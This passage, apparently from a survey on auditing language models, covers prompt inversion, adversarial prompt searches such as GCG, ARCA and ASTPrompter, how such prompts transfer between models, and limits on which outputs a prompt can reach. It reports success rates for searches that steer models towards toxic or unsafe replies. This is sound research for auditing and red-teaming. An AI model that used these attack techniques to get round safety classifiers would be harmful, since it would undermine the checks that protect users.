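*Was it Slander?* describes a case where this matters. Skapars and colleagues imagine that the developer of a quiz program receives a complaint that it told a family "Your face is ugly". The user doesn't give the prompt. The program may have insulted someone who asked an innocent question, followed a request for an insult, or never written the sentence.

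To find out what the user typed, the developer needs what Skapars and colleagues call exact inversion, which means reconstructing the prompt x from only the output y = f(x) and the model f. They assume that f always gives the same output for the same prompt. A weak inversion only has to find a prompt that makes the output at least as likely as the original prompt does, so it can show that the model is capable of writing the sentence but not what the user typed. Guessing the prompt by common sense is also unreliable. For example, GPT-2 is more likely to write "Your face is ugly" after "Your face is pretty." than after a direct request for an insult, though both probabilities are tiny.

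Skapars and colleagues' genetic search never recovered an original prompt, even when 99% of its results were weak inversions. Its prompts were most like the originals when it started from guesses by Morris and colleagues' inverse model. From there, the search made the prompts better at producing the output, raising weak inversion from 72% to 83%, but less like what the user had written, lowering BLEU from 19 to 15. Longer runs of 40 hours, on 50 exchanges with GPT-2 and Llama 2, still recovered no prompt exactly. Skapars and colleagues conclude that weak inversion can't stand in for exact inversion.

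The samples were small, and genetic search is a crude method. The later SODA search does better, but 92% of the prompts it accepted as matches were wrong when the output was three tokens long, and 79% were wrong at five tokens. "Your face is ugly" is about that long, so if the developer found an innocent question that led to the insult, it would probably not be the question the user had asked. These error rates come from prompts of at most three tokens, and longer prompts would leave even more candidates.

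SODA made no false matches when it had the model's scores for the two most likely tokens at each step. In a separate test with all the scores, it also made none when it assumed the wrong prompt length. So the scores could show whether a candidate prompt was the real one, but a user who posts a screenshot doesn't have them, and a company that stored them could have stored the prompt just as easily.

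## Checking a found prompt and what its tokens do

A search stops when a prompt passes its test, usually that one model, given one exact list of tokens, writes the target under greedy decoding. An auditor also needs to know whether the prompt works when someone types it, how often it works, which of its tokens matter and whether it works on other models. Checking first whether it works when typed saves effort, because users can't send a prompt that fails this check.

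### Decoding the prompt and tokenising it again

The first check is to turn the found prompt into text, tokenise that text and run the model again. A gradient search picks tokens directly, so it can produce sequences that the tokeniser never would. For example, it might put "gov" before "ernor", while the tokeniser may encode "governor" as one token. A user who sent the prompt as text would then give the model a different input from the one that passed the test.

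The tokens that a language model writes rarely change in this round trip. *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?* (2026) re-encoded 2,048 sampled answers for each model and task. With Qwen3-1.7B, between 0.05% and 0.39% came back as different tokens. The smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B was an exception on maths problems, at 4.1% and 5.2%. Language models learn from normally tokenised text, so they mostly produce normal tokenisations. A gradient search doesn't favour them, so the tokens in its prompts probably change far more often.

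Changing a prompt's tokens doesn't always change the model's behaviour. *The Tokens Remember* (2026) tested models on the same text split into tokens in different ways, and some versions still produced the same fact while others did not. Measurements inside the model partly predicted which versions would work, but for a single prompt it is easier to run the model and check the output.

A prompt that fails this check works only for someone who can send token numbers to the model directly. Auditors can avoid such failures by scoring text instead of tokens during the search. In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) decode every candidate before scoring it, because they score it on two models with different tokenisers.

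### Running it as users would

A chat service wraps each message in a template that marks the start of each turn and often puts hidden instructions at the top. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) describes a server that rebuilds the whole prompt from stored text and retokenises it at every turn. When one of the model's reserved control tokens had leaked into the text, the server encoded it as ordinary characters. The same would happen to a control token in a found prompt.

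The template also puts other tokens between the prompt and the output. GPT-2 completes "Florida governor" with "Rick Scott" because a name can follow directly. A chat model that received those words as a message would more likely reply with a sentence about the office. A prompt that works as raw text but fails inside the template reveals something about the network, but it won't produce that behaviour for customers.

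The auditor should then sample many responses at the service's own settings. If a hundred runs never produce the target, its true rate is probably below about 3%. Fifty runs are too few to rule out rare outputs, because a prompt that produces the target 6% of the time would still miss it in all fifty runs about one time in 22. A prompt can pass the greedy test and still almost never work under sampling. For a public service, such a prompt matters less than one that fails the greedy test but works in a third of samples.

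### Measuring how far a prompt has drifted

The next check is to change the prompt and see what happens to the output. A changed prompt may still produce a similar response, so a yes-or-no test can miss much of the effect. Melamed and colleagues compare two prompts by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the responses they lead to:

D(x‖x′) = average of log p(r|x) − log p(r|x′), over responses r that the model writes after x

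Suppose a model has only two possible responses, A and B. After a readable prompt it writes A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, and after a garbled prompt it writes each with probability 0.5. The divergence is 0.8 × log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19.

A second garbled prompt might assign a probability of 0.99 to A and 0.01 to B. Its divergence is 0.43, so it counts as a worse match, although it is the best of the three prompts for producing A. The measure therefore suits an auditor who wants to replace one prompt with another or see how much a small edit matters, but it is the wrong measure for finding the best prompt for a single target.

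Language models have too many possible responses to sum over, so Melamed and colleagues estimated the divergence from the 100 responses they had sampled for each readable prompt. They call the garbled prompts with the lowest estimated divergence "evil twins". A fair score requires new responses, because the search can overfit the prompt to the original 100.

### Deleting and replacing tokens

If a prompt still works without one of its tokens, the auditor shouldn't treat that token as meaningful. If almost any change breaks the prompt, the finding applies only to that exact string, which a user is unlikely to enter by chance.

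Removing or replacing a single token broke more than 70% of the working 20-token prompts that Cherepanova and Zou found, and changing two or more broke over 90%. Removing the punctuation broke 97%. They counted a prompt as working only if the model reproduced a whole sentence exactly, so some of the broken prompts may still have produced nearly the same sentence.

Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, looked at what the individual tokens do. They let Pythia-6.9B, an open model, continue passages from Wikipedia, and then used GCG to find ten-token prompts that led to exactly the same continuations. This gave 208 garbled prompts to study. They pruned each one as follows:

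1. Delete each token in turn and run the model on the nine that remain.
2. If any of the shorter prompts gives the same output, keep one of them.
3. Repeat from the shorter prompt until every further deletion changes the output.

About 73% of the prompts could lose at least one token, and those lost 2.6 on average, so roughly a fifth of all the tokens did nothing. That is a minimum, because the procedure can miss tokens that are removable only in pairs. Rakotonirina and colleagues think many of the unneeded tokens were there only because the search required ten. Digits, punctuation, bits of code and similar tokens made up 47% of those deleted but 24% of the rest. The share of prompts that could be shortened also varied by model and was 86% for the larger Pythia-12B but only 27% for a version of OLMo trained to follow instructions.

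The last token could almost never be removed, and it was often easy to understand. Most pairs of neighbouring tokens in the garbled prompts never occur in Pythia's training data, but the pair formed by the prompt's last token and the output's first token is about as common as pairs in ordinary text. For the output "attack the body's own tissues", the garbled prompt contains "autoimmune" and "antibodies" and ends in "they". The prompt for "The film is a mess, but it's a mess that's worth seeing." contains "critics" and ends with an opening quotation mark, as the original passage did. A chat template would separate the last token from the output, which is one reason to expect these prompts to fail in a chat product.

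Rakotonirina and colleagues then tried 10,000 common tokens in every position of the pruned prompts. About 76% of the prompts' tokens had at least one substitute that left the output unchanged. The average number of substitutes was 303 but the median was only 15, because the tokens behave in two ways. Fillers can't be deleted, but hundreds of unrelated tokens can replace them. Keywords have few substitutes, and these tend to be related in meaning, such as "Irish" for "Ireland" or "Iran" for "Tehran".

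Some substitutions changed the output in a sensible way. When "Toronto" replaced "Phoenix" in one garbled prompt, "the largest city in Arizona" became "the largest city in Canada". The general tendency is weaker than this example suggests. Among the 3% of substitutions that changed exactly one word of the output, the new prompt token was closer in meaning to the new output word than to the old one 59% of the time, compared with 48% for the original token.

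The four researchers also marked the tokens that looked important. These tokens had a median of 2 substitutes, compared with 15 for the others. The researchers could see the output while marking, so this shows that people can partly explain a garbled prompt afterwards, but not that they could predict what it would do.

In an earlier, less encouraging result, Melamed and colleagues found that replacing each of the first six tokens with the marker for an unknown token usually damaged garbled prompts more than readable ones. That marker is probably an unusual input itself, so the test can't distinguish a keyword from a filler token, which could be swapped for another ordinary token.

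Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, deleted tokens from optimized prompts and measured the KL divergence from the full prompt. They used 17 open models and a small model with whole-word tokens, trained on children's stories. One token usually mattered far more than the rest. In base models it was most often a punctuation mark, and nouns were the largest group otherwise.

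In the story model, deleting the full stop from "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass." gave a divergence of 14.8, while deleting "Tom" gave 7.7. The garbled counterpart is a list of words that includes "Bee", "Bananas" and "goat" and ends in "dancers." Deleting its full stop gave 16.2, and no other deletion gave more than 2.8. After a full stop, the model starts a new sentence whatever came before, which may be why deleting it has such a large effect in both prompts.

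The match between these pairs was loose, however, because the study kept any garbled prompt whose divergence from the readable one was at most 10. At that limit, a typical response to the readable prompt is about 22,000 times less probable after the garbled one.

### Shuffling tokens

If a prompt still works after its tokens are shuffled, an auditor can read it as a list of keywords. Most garbled prompts stop working. When Rakotonirina and colleagues shuffled the pruned prompts, the new outputs had a BLEU score of 0.03 against the old ones, where 1 is a perfect match. Keeping the last token in place raised the score only to 0.06. The scores may be low partly because shuffling splits words made of several tokens. Where two neighbouring tokens also occurred together in Pythia's training data, they were in their more common order 60.5% of the time, so the garbled prompts have a little natural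 word order.

Melamed and colleagues compared how shuffling affects garbled and readable prompts. In all seven Pythia models they tested, the readable prompt in every pair was more sensitive to shuffling. The same was true of 97% of pairs with Phi-2, but only 25% with Mistral 7B. Vicuna showed no clear difference. Sensitivity to word order therefore seems to depend more on the model than on whether a person can read the prompt.

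Readable prompts respond similarly to these tests. Rakotonirina and colleagues ran the same pruning on the original Wikipedia passages and removed 61% of the tokens without changing the output. The passages averaged 39 tokens, so more could be removed than from a ten-token prompt, but pruning also removed some of the last ten tokens in 95% of them. The final token was again the hardest to remove. Unnecessary tokens are therefore not a sign that a prompt is degenerate.

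### Trying it on other models

As with the prompts from reverse models, transfer to other models suggests that a prompt relies on something many models share. If a prompt works only on the target model, the cause may be a meaningless quirk or the mistake the auditor was looking for.

Jones and colleagues ran GPT-3 on 100 three-token prompts that ARCA had found for GPT-2, each with a two-token toxic comment as its target. GPT-3 wrote the target's first token for half of them, which is a generous measure because one matching token can be a coincidence. It wrote something toxic for only 20 of the prompts, so it probably reproduced the full target less often than that.

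Rakotonirina, Dessì and colleagues (2023) tested AutoPrompt across 15 models in an earlier study, *Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?* Each prompt was five tokens long and had to elicit one kind of fact, such as where a person was born, for any name placed before it. Prompts found with BERT, a Google model that fills in blanks, were 50% accurate on that model, 47% on a larger BERT and 5% on the smallest GPT-2. They averaged 26.9% over all 15 models, the same as always giving the most common answer for each kind of fact.

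Differences between tokenisers explain some of the loss. AutoPrompt can join word pieces into strings such as "slalomgraphers", which another model's tokeniser may split differently. Using BERT to propose tokens and Google's T5 to choose among them raised the average to 29.5%, and the share of real words in the prompts from 82% to 86%. But prompts from BERT paired with GPT-2 were 89% real words and hardly transferred better than those from BERT alone, so a higher share of real words is not enough to make prompts transfer well.

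The evil twins did much better. Melamed and colleagues took 100 twins found on Vicuna and ran them on a range of open and commercial models. They then asked GPT-4 whether each response answered the original, readable prompt. Gemini Pro's responses got the top score for 75 of the twins, GPT-4's for 62 and Claude 3 Haiku's for 36. Vicuna's responses got it for 71, so some twins didn't work well even on the model they were made for.

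These searches started from GPT-4's readable guess at each prompt, and many of the original words survived. For "Name two ways to aerate soil.", the twin is "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno". It contains "aerate soil" and "ways", and "két" is Hungarian for "two". A model trained on even a little Hungarian could get most of the request from these words, so it's less surprising that other models can answer it. The test didn't include the surviving words on their own, which would have shown whether the rest of the string helps.

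*Spurious Prompts* (2026) studied prompts without such words, using a language model to search for irrelevant prompts that improve another model's test scores. The prompts it found for an OLMo 3 model generally transferred poorly to other models and other tests, but kept some of their effect between two sets of maths problems.

The evidence on how model size affects prompt transfer is mixed. Within the Pythia family, Melamed and colleagues found that prompts from large models worked well on small ones, but transfer in the other direction was weaker. This is a drawback for an auditor who hopes to save computing time by searching on a small model. Across the 15 models in the AutoPrompt study, however, prompts from larger models lost more accuracy when used on other models. Those models differed in design and training data as well as size, so the Pythia result is better evidence about the effect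 of size.

### Accidents of the search or usable content

Garbled prompts that produce the target output may do so by accident. A network responds to every string, and a search through enough strings will find some that happen to raise the right probabilities. Alternatively, the prompts may carry content that the model extracts much as it would from a readable prompt.

The best evidence that machine-made prompts work by accident comes from inside the models. Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023), in *Unnatural language processing*, compared human prompts with AutoPrompt's on two models from Meta. The prompt "Antarctica = sequelsStationrough" did better than reasonable English prompts at eliciting the continent a place belongs to. They also measured how much the internal units activated by different prompts overlapped, on a scale from 0 to 100. The overlap was 33 to 66 between prompts of the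 same kind, but no more than 26 between human and machine-made prompts. They suggest that the models have by chance developed a separate pathway for unnatural text.

Melamed, McCabe and Huang likewise found that a simple classifier could tell garbled prompts from readable ones using a small number of activations. But setting those activations to zero mostly impaired garbled prompts no more than readable ones. The difference in activations may therefore not be what makes garbled prompts work. A string of rare tokens would activate unusual units even if the output depended only on the few familiar words in it.

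Duan and colleagues argue that the content of the tokens matters. They started from a readable statement, shuffled its words, inserted exclamation marks and then swapped tokens to make two models more likely to translate the string back into the original. They gave the resulting strings, each followed by a question in plain English, to five other models, including GPT-4o. The table shows the five models' average accuracy.

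| Context given to the model | Facts about invented companies and people | Simple maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| Original statement | 98% | 88% |
| Shuffled words with exclamation marks | 54% | 27% |
| Garbled text after the search | 80% | 54% |

Because the facts were invented, the models could only have got them from the garbled text. The results also held up when the text came in one turn and the question in the next, with accuracy of 86% on the facts and 51% on the maths.

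Ordinary words carry most of the content. The garbled version of a maths problem about starfish still includes "starfish", "collected" and every number needed for the answer. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that their strings inevitably keep words from the original, and that results were much worse when they removed those words. The search raised accuracy well above that of the shuffled words, but it did not create a new language with its own vocabulary.

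A garbled prompt can also work without conveying a request. *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent* (2026) studied incoherent-looking prompts that change a model's persona, and found that some work by making certain answers more likely whatever the question. "Antarctica" may do the same in the continent prompt if many of the places in the test are there. It would then raise the score without helping the model understand the question.

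The keywords, the readable last tokens and the successful transfer of the evil twins fit the content reading, while the fillers, the fragility and the many prompts that don't transfer fit the accident reading. Most garbled prompts are probably mixtures. An auditor can test a particular one by pruning it and writing a readable prompt from what is left. For the film review, "critics" and the quotation mark suggest a prompt such as `Many critics wrote, "`. If Pythia continues this with the same sentence, the auditor has used the garbled prompt to find a natural one. If it doesn't, the auditor can't yet explain why the garbled prompt works.

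## How often the prompts found are natural

An auditor who finds a garbled prompt can sometimes prune it and rewrite it as a readable one. How often this is necessary depends on how many of the prompts the search returns are already natural. Researchers have measured naturalness by computing perplexity, by reading the prompts, by using language models as judges and by comparing the prompts with gold prompts, but all of these measures can mislead.

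### Perplexity and its blind spots

A prompt's log-perplexity is the average of −log p over its tokens, where p is the probability the scoring language model assigns to each token. A log-perplexity of 3 corresponds to a perplexity of about 20, and each further point multiplies the perplexity by about 2.7.

Repetition lowers a prompt's perplexity. Suppose a prompt consists of five tokens of near-gibberish, with a perplexity of 100, written four times in a row. Because the text repeats, a language model might give each token in the last three copies a probability of 0.9. The log-perplexity of the whole prompt is then (5 × 4.61 + 15 × 0.11) / 20, or about 1.2, which makes its perplexity 3.4. Most ordinary sentences have a much higher perplexity. A prompt can also have a low perplexity despite containing a very unlikely token. If nine tokens of a ten-token prompt have a probability of 1/5 each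 and the tenth has one in a million, the perplexity is only 17. A prompt that asks the model to repeat the target also passes a perplexity test easily.

The score also depends on the scoring model. In *ASTPrompter*, Hardy, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained language models to write conversation turns and scored the turns under several target models. Turns written by the model based on Llama 3.1 8B had an average log-perplexity of 3.17 under Llama (a perplexity of about 24) and 2.07 under Qwen-7B (about 8). Part of this gap probably comes from the different tokenisers, and the conversations weren't identical, but the gap is larger than some of the gaps between methods.

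Using the target model as the scorer causes another problem when the search has a fluency term. The search has already pushed the prompt towards whatever the target model rates as probable, including its quirks, so a good score is to be expected. *PromptEvolver* (2026), which searches for a description that would make an image generator reproduce a given picture, avoids this by scoring with a model from another family. A Qwen vision-language model helps to write the descriptions, and a Mistral model scores them.

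Over 500 pictures, the average log-perplexity was 6.88 for PEZ and 7.10 for STEPS, another gradient method. *PromptEvolver*'s descriptions averaged about 2.9, only 0.14 above those the vision-language model wrote without any search. These averages correspond to perplexities of about 970 for PEZ and 18 for *PromptEvolver*, and a different scoring model would be unlikely to close that gap.

The middle of the ranking is harder to interpret. CLIP Interrogator scored 4.05, a perplexity of 57. Wen and colleagues explain that it uses a captioning model and a large curated collection of prompts. Mistral may assign its descriptions low probability as prose even if they resemble what people type into an image generator.

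Jones and colleagues used GPT-3 to score prompts that ARCA had found for two-token text targets without a fluency term, taking 100 prompts of each length from two to eight tokens. At every length, the prompts for GPT-J had lower log-perplexity than those for GPT-2. The gap ranged from 0.6 to 5.0 and averaged 1.8, which is a sixfold difference in perplexity. Jones and colleagues conclude that ARCA's prompts become more natural as the audited models get larger.

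Two models are weak evidence for a trend. ARCA also succeeded less often on GPT-J, at least with the senators' names. If the targets it missed were the ones that only strange prompts can produce, the prompts it found would look more natural for that reason alone. The gap was widest for the shortest prompts, where the average covers very few tokens.

The randomly chosen examples for GPT-J include "it utterly computer" and "to little downright". All of these words are common, which probably helps the score, but people are unlikely to type either phrase.

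### Readers and gold prompts

People can easily tell that "it utterly computer" is not natural, but almost all the human judgements in this field come from the people who built the methods, and they use words loosely. Wen and colleagues call PEZ's prompts "human readable" and in the same sentence describe them as a mixture of real words and gibberish. Suhail and colleagues make a much stronger claim, calling some of their reconstructions "nearly indistinguishable from the originals". Jones and colleagues called many of ARCA's prompts unnatural or gibberish, and judged by eye that those for GPT-J were better. They printed a random selection, so readers can judge for themselves.

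No study of prompt inversion appears to have asked independent readers to rate how natural the prompts are. Such a study would have to hide the target output from readers, because knowing it can make a nonsensical prompt seem sensible. Someone who knows that GPT-2 answered "Ed Markey", for example, will look for a connection with "Russia USPS chairman". The study should also include prompts written by people. If readers accept only 90% of those as natural, a search method can't reasonably score much higher.

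Gold prompts are a useful standard for judging naturalness because real prompts are often untidy. One quiz question in the BayesPrompt test reads "who won the 2018 formula 1 french grand pix tournament". A strict grammar test would penalize it even though a person wrote it.

Similarity to the original prompt is a poor measure of naturalness, because a natural question may share few words with the original. Similarity of effect is also a poor measure. The evil twins of Melamed and colleagues were unreadable, and such a prompt can even make the target output more likely than the original does. Gabrielli, Sestito and Masi (2025), in *Inverse Language Modeling towards Robust and Grounded LLMs*, used GCG on a small model, SmolLM-360M. One target was "to change the world", which originally followed "Ruiz notes that writing also has the power". GCG found a string beginning "Report Global feminism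 agenda" that lowered the loss on the target from 5.91 to 4.60. If these losses are totals for the whole phrase, the string made the target 3.7 times as likely as the original text did.

A search that exactly recovers a natural gold prompt has found a natural prompt, and it doesn't need to favour fluent text to do so. Skapars and colleagues found that a fluency penalty made very little difference to how well SODA recovered its inputs.

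### The judge's verdict on BayesPrompt

To compare readability, Nando Tezoh and colleagues had a language model judge four questions for each of 371 quiz answers, one each from BayesPrompt, PEZ, plain GCG and GCG with the prior in its objective. BayesPrompt's question came first in 329 cases (89%), compared with 23 for PEZ, 13 for plain GCG and 6 for GCG with the prior. In a separate test of grammar, most of BayesPrompt's questions scored between 0.9 and 1, while the other methods' scores peaked between 0.4 and 0.5.

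Of the methods whose prompts were judged, only BayesPrompt started from a question generated by a reverse language model, so the judge would have seen a fairly fluent question even if the sampler had rejected every edit. GCG with the prior, when given the same kind of start, found prompts that came close to BayesPrompt's, but the judge was not shown them.

The printed examples suggest that the comparison would have been much closer. For "Roger Federer", GCG with the prior and a reverse-model start found "who won the world's defeating singles player in tennis?" PEZ, from the same kind of start, found "who won the world's men singles player in tennis?" Neither is clearly worse than BayesPrompt's question about a 2018 award, which ends in "tennis wikipedia page". Plain GCG still returned gibberish, and PEZ's prompts were still far less fluent on average than real questions, so BayesPrompt would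 probably keep a large lead over those two.

The judge's instructions also included the names of the four methods, which a fair test would hide. They asked for a single ranking based on naturalness, relevance to the target answer and words shared with it, with relevance counting most, so a win doesn't measure naturalness alone. This may be why PEZ, whose prompts often contain topical words such as "championships" and "gearbox", won more often than GCG with the prior, even though PEZ's grammar scores were slightly lower. If the judge counted shared words in a prompt's favour, it also rewarded copying from the answer.

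The judge could not reject all four questions, so a garbled one such as "was the and fought in ww1 together too?" could win if the other three were also garbled.

The instructions also did not cover whether a question produced its target answer. Nando Tezoh and colleagues print 13 of BayesPrompt's questions beside answers that seem to be the model's own, and 11 of those answers are not the target. When the target was the date Texas joined the United States, BayesPrompt returned "when did the t book first be around", with the answer "around 1960". When the target was the year Michigan last beat Ohio State in Columbus, it returned "when did rabbit hole episode of friends come out?", with a day in September 1998 as the answer. That question is nearly perfect English, but it has nothing to do with football.

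Plain GCG also reached the target in only two of the 13 cases, so BayesPrompt's prompts were not unusually ineffective. The 13 examples aren't a random sample, but they show that a question can be grammatical and still be useless to an auditor.

### What fluency costs

If natural prompts were always less effective, an auditor would have to choose between naturalness and effectiveness. Hardy and colleagues measured this trade-off. Their target model, Llama 3.1 8B without chat training, continued harmless conversations from Reddit, and a second model wrote turns intended to steer the target towards unsafe text. The reward for a turn was a safety classifier's score for the result plus γ times the turn's average log-probability per token under the target model. A larger γ favours turns that the target model might have written itself.

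The table gives the results for three rounds of conversation, with γ set to 0.25 for ASTPrompter. Success is the share of the target model's replies that the classifier rated more likely unsafe than not.

| Who wrote the turns | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama without further training | 3.07 | 21 | 2.6% |
| Llama fine-tuned on a public set of prompts | 3.53 | 34 | 7.4% |
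| ASTPrompter | 3.67 | 39 | 39.0% |
| People trying to provoke a chatbot | 4.28 | 72 | 3.0% |
| AdvPrompter, an earlier trained model | 4.42 | 83 | 5.7% |

ASTPrompter succeeded five times as often as the fine-tuned model, and its turns were only slightly less probable. Hardy and colleagues varied γ between 0 and 1 and found that lower values raised both success and perplexity, so there was a trade-off between success and probability. Yet among the turns from any one source, the more probable ones succeeded more often.

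These two findings are compatible. A model trained only for success is not rewarded for fluency, so it drifts into odd text. But a turn that is unusually odd for its writer may confuse the target model. Perplexity should therefore be included in the objective from the start, as Hardy and colleagues also conclude.

The trade-off is probably steeper for a fixed target output, because few ordinary prompts lead to one particular sentence, while many ordinary conversations can lead to some kind of unsafe reply. In the quiz test, the prior eliminated GCG's entire advantage in likelihood over the real questions. Hardy and colleagues ran each test with only one random seed.

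Perplexity may be a poor measure of how natural a prompt is, because the human-written prompts had nearly twice the perplexity of ASTPrompter's. Hardy and colleagues therefore distinguish fluent text from likely text. Low perplexity under the target model means that the model might have produced the text, but people don't write like that model.

### The results by method

The next table lists the main results. For the quiz answers, the success column counts the printed examples whose listed answer matches the target exactly.

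| Method | Target | Success | Measure of naturalness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARCA (Jones and colleagues) | Senators' names, GPT-2 | 72% | Authors' reading | Some sensible phrases, many lists of words |
| ARCA (Jones and colleagues) | Short toxic comments, GPT-2 and GPT-J | Under half of three-token targets | Log-perplexity under GPT-3 | 1.8 lower on average for GPT-J |
| Plain GCG (Nando Tezoh and colleagues) | Quiz answers, Llama 1B | 2 of 13 examples | Model judge | First in 13 of 371 |
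| GCG with the prior, random start | Same | 0 of 13 examples | Model judge | First in 6 of 371 |
| PEZ, random start | Same | 0 of 13 examples | Model judge | First in 23 of 371 |
| BayesPrompt | Same | 2 of 13 examples | Model judge | First in 329 of 371 |
| Reverse-order model (Pfau and colleagues) | Chosen toxic statements, Pythia | Better than GCG | Authors' description | Natural language |
| PTP (Suhail and colleagues) | Replies to real chat prompts, Qwen | 61.8% on a doubtful exact-match score for the replies | Authors' reading | Some nearly indistinguishable from the originals |
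| Investigators (Li and colleagues) | Common misconceptions, Llama 8B | 85%, with 25 prompts per target | Authors' reading | Readable examples, some of them role-play |
| ASTPrompter (Hardy and colleagues) | Any unsafe reply, Llama 8B | 39% | Perplexity under the target model | 39, against 72 for human prompts |
| PEZ in the *PromptEvolver* test | Pictures | Not comparable | Log-perplexity under Mistral | 6.88, against about 2.9 for *PromptEvolver* |

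Gradient searches that start from random tokens mostly return unnatural prompts, while methods that start from a language model's own writing mostly return readable ones. The results in the table can't be combined into a single frequency, though. A senator's name is a much easier target than a full reply, and an older base model such as GPT-2 responds to different prompts than a chat model does. The last two columns also mix scores, rankings and impressions, which have no common scale.

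Success and naturalness are also often measured on different sets of prompts. The perplexity figures for ARCA exclude the targets it failed to reach, while the judge ranked BayesPrompt's questions for all 371 answers, whether or not they worked. Li and colleagues used a version of Llama 8B both as the target and as the judge of whether its replies contained the misconception, so even the 85% needs an independent check.

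### A figure that would answer the question

The most useful figure for an auditor would be the share of all targets for which a method finds at least one prompt that is successful, natural and non-trivial. The table does not include this figure.

Suppose a method returns 25 prompts for each of 100 targets. All the numbers here are made up.

| Requirement | Targets that meet it |
|---|---|
| At least one prompt produces the target | 80 |
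| At least one of these working prompts is natural to read | 50 |
| At least one of these natural, working prompts is not a copy, a translation or a request to repeat | 35 |

The method's score is 35%. The researchers might also find that 90 of the 100 targets have a readable prompt, whether or not it works. They could truthfully report 80% success and 90% readability, and a reader who multiplied the two would expect a score of 72%. That is about twice the real score, because for many targets no single prompt is both readable and successful, and some prompts that are both are trivial.

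With only 100 targets, the 95% confidence interval around 35% runs from about 26% to 45%, so small differences between methods could be due to chance. The number of prompts per target also has to appear beside the score. If each prompt independently had a 10% chance of meeting all three requirements, one prompt per target would give a score of 10% and 25 prompts would give 93%.

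## When the search finds no prompt

A search can fail to find a prompt for a target output for three reasons: no prompt of the length tried works, a working prompt exists but the search missed it, or the search found one but the success test was too strict and rejected it. The failure reveals a limit of the target model only if no prompt works, so an auditor can't conclude from a failed search alone that the model can't produce the output.

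### Which outputs a prompt can reach

Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, treat the question as one of control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how to steer systems such as aircraft. They take a fixed text, c, and put a prompt x of at most k tokens in front of it. The reachable set contains every output that some such prompt can bring about:

R_k(c) = {y : greedy decoding writes y after x and c, for some x of at most k tokens}

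Raising k can only enlarge the reachable set. They call a model k-ε controllable on a collection of fixed texts and targets if at most a share ε of the targets lie outside the reachable set. If 3 of 100 targets can't be reached with ten tokens, the model is 10-0.03 controllable.

Finding a prompt that produces a target proves that the target is in the reachable set, but a failed search doesn't prove that it is outside the set. The share of targets that a search reaches is therefore a lower bound on the share in the set.

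Bhargava and colleagues used single-token targets and fixed texts of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia. They searched for prompts of up to three tokens with their own greedy method, and for prompts of four to ten tokens with GCG. The table shows the results for Falcon-7b, an open model.

| Target token | Reached with at most ten prompt tokens |
|---|---|
| The token that really came next in the article | 97.2% |
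| One of the 75 tokens the model considered most likely | 89.4% |
| A token drawn evenly from the most to the least likely | 46.4% |

They also tested Falcon-40b and Llama-7b. On all three models, the search reached the true next token more than 97% of the time and the top 75 tokens at least 85% of the time. Some of the least likely tokens became the most likely with a prompt of four tokens or fewer. Among the evenly drawn tokens that the search reached, a token's original rank was almost unrelated to how long the prompt had to be. An output's low probability is therefore poor evidence that no prompt can produce it.

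Bhargava and colleagues describe the other 53.6% of the uniformly sampled tokens as unreachable, but their method can't establish this, because a better search might have reached some of them.

Some tokens may be unreachable, however long the prompt. The model scores each token by multiplying the final hidden state by a fixed list of numbers for that token. Suppose the hidden state were a single number h, and three tokens had the fixed numbers 1, 2 and 3. Their scores would be h, 2h and 3h. The third token scores highest when h is positive, and the first when h is negative. The second can only tie, when h = 0, so greedy decoding would practically never choose it, although sampling could pick it a third of the time in that case. Real hidden states have hundreds or thousands of numbers, so many more tokens can each have a state where they score highest. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*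 (2025) notes that this problem, known as the softmax bottleneck, can leave a model unable to predict some tokens, but cites evidence that real models can probably still predict all of them.

### A proven limit for one attention layer

Bhargava and colleagues also prove that some outputs of a single attention layer are unreachable. At each position, an attention layer combines information from different tokens by computing a weighted average of vectors, one from each token. A prompt in front of the fixed text adds its own vectors to the average and reduces the weight of the fixed text's vectors.

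Suppose the layer's output at some position has to equal a particular vector. The fixed text's contribution has a part that points along this vector and a part at right angles to it, and the prompt has to cancel the part at right angles. Let b be the length of that part when there is no prompt. The theorem states that no prompt of k tokens or fewer can succeed if, at any position,

b > kγ, where γ = e^α × s / g

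Here s is the greatest length that a prompt token's vector can have, e^α is the greatest raw weight that the position can give to a prompt token, and g is the total raw weight it gives to the fixed text. Before the layer divides by the total weight, the part to cancel has length g × b, and k prompt tokens can contribute at most k × e^α × s. If g × b is larger, the prompt can't cancel that part. With γ at 0.5 and b at 3, a prompt needs at least six tokens, and even six may not be enough.

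This doesn't prove that any text is unreachable for a whole model. A model has many layers, and greedy decoding only requires the right token to have the highest score. Many different final vectors meet that requirement. The theorem also rules nothing out when there is no fixed text to overcome, as when ARCA looks for a senator's name.

It does suggest why long outputs are hard to steer. The tokens the model has already written act as fixed text for the rest of the output. Each adds to g, which lowers γ, so a prompt of the same length has less influence. This fits Cherepanova and Zou's suggestion that a prompt mainly affects the first few tokens of the output.

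### From one token to many

Bhargava and colleagues leave outputs of several tokens to future work, and their high success rates may not hold for longer outputs. A single prompt would have to make each token in the target the model's first choice in turn. One prompt might make the model produce "over", and another might make it produce "lazy" after "over the", while no single prompt does both.

Under greedy decoding, each prompt has only one output, so the number of distinct outputs can't exceed the number of prompts. GPT-2 has about 10⁴⁷ ten-token prompts but 10⁹⁴ twenty-token sequences, so ten-token prompts can produce at most one in 10⁴⁷ of those sequences. But if twenty tokens could sensibly come next at each point, only about 10²⁶ of the sequences would be sensible. That is fewer than the number of prompts, so counting alone would not rule out any sensible sequence.

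*On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (2025) proves a related limit for transformers that take their own output vector as the next input, without choosing a token in between. Each transformer block adds a vector of bounded size to its input, so the second output must stay within a fixed distance of the first, whatever the prompt. The network therefore can't produce two vectors further apart than that in succession, even if it can produce each separately. The theorem doesn't apply directly to language models, because they feed back tokens instead of vectors, but it shows how a limit can appear at the second step that wasn't there at the first.

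### What a normalised success rate hides

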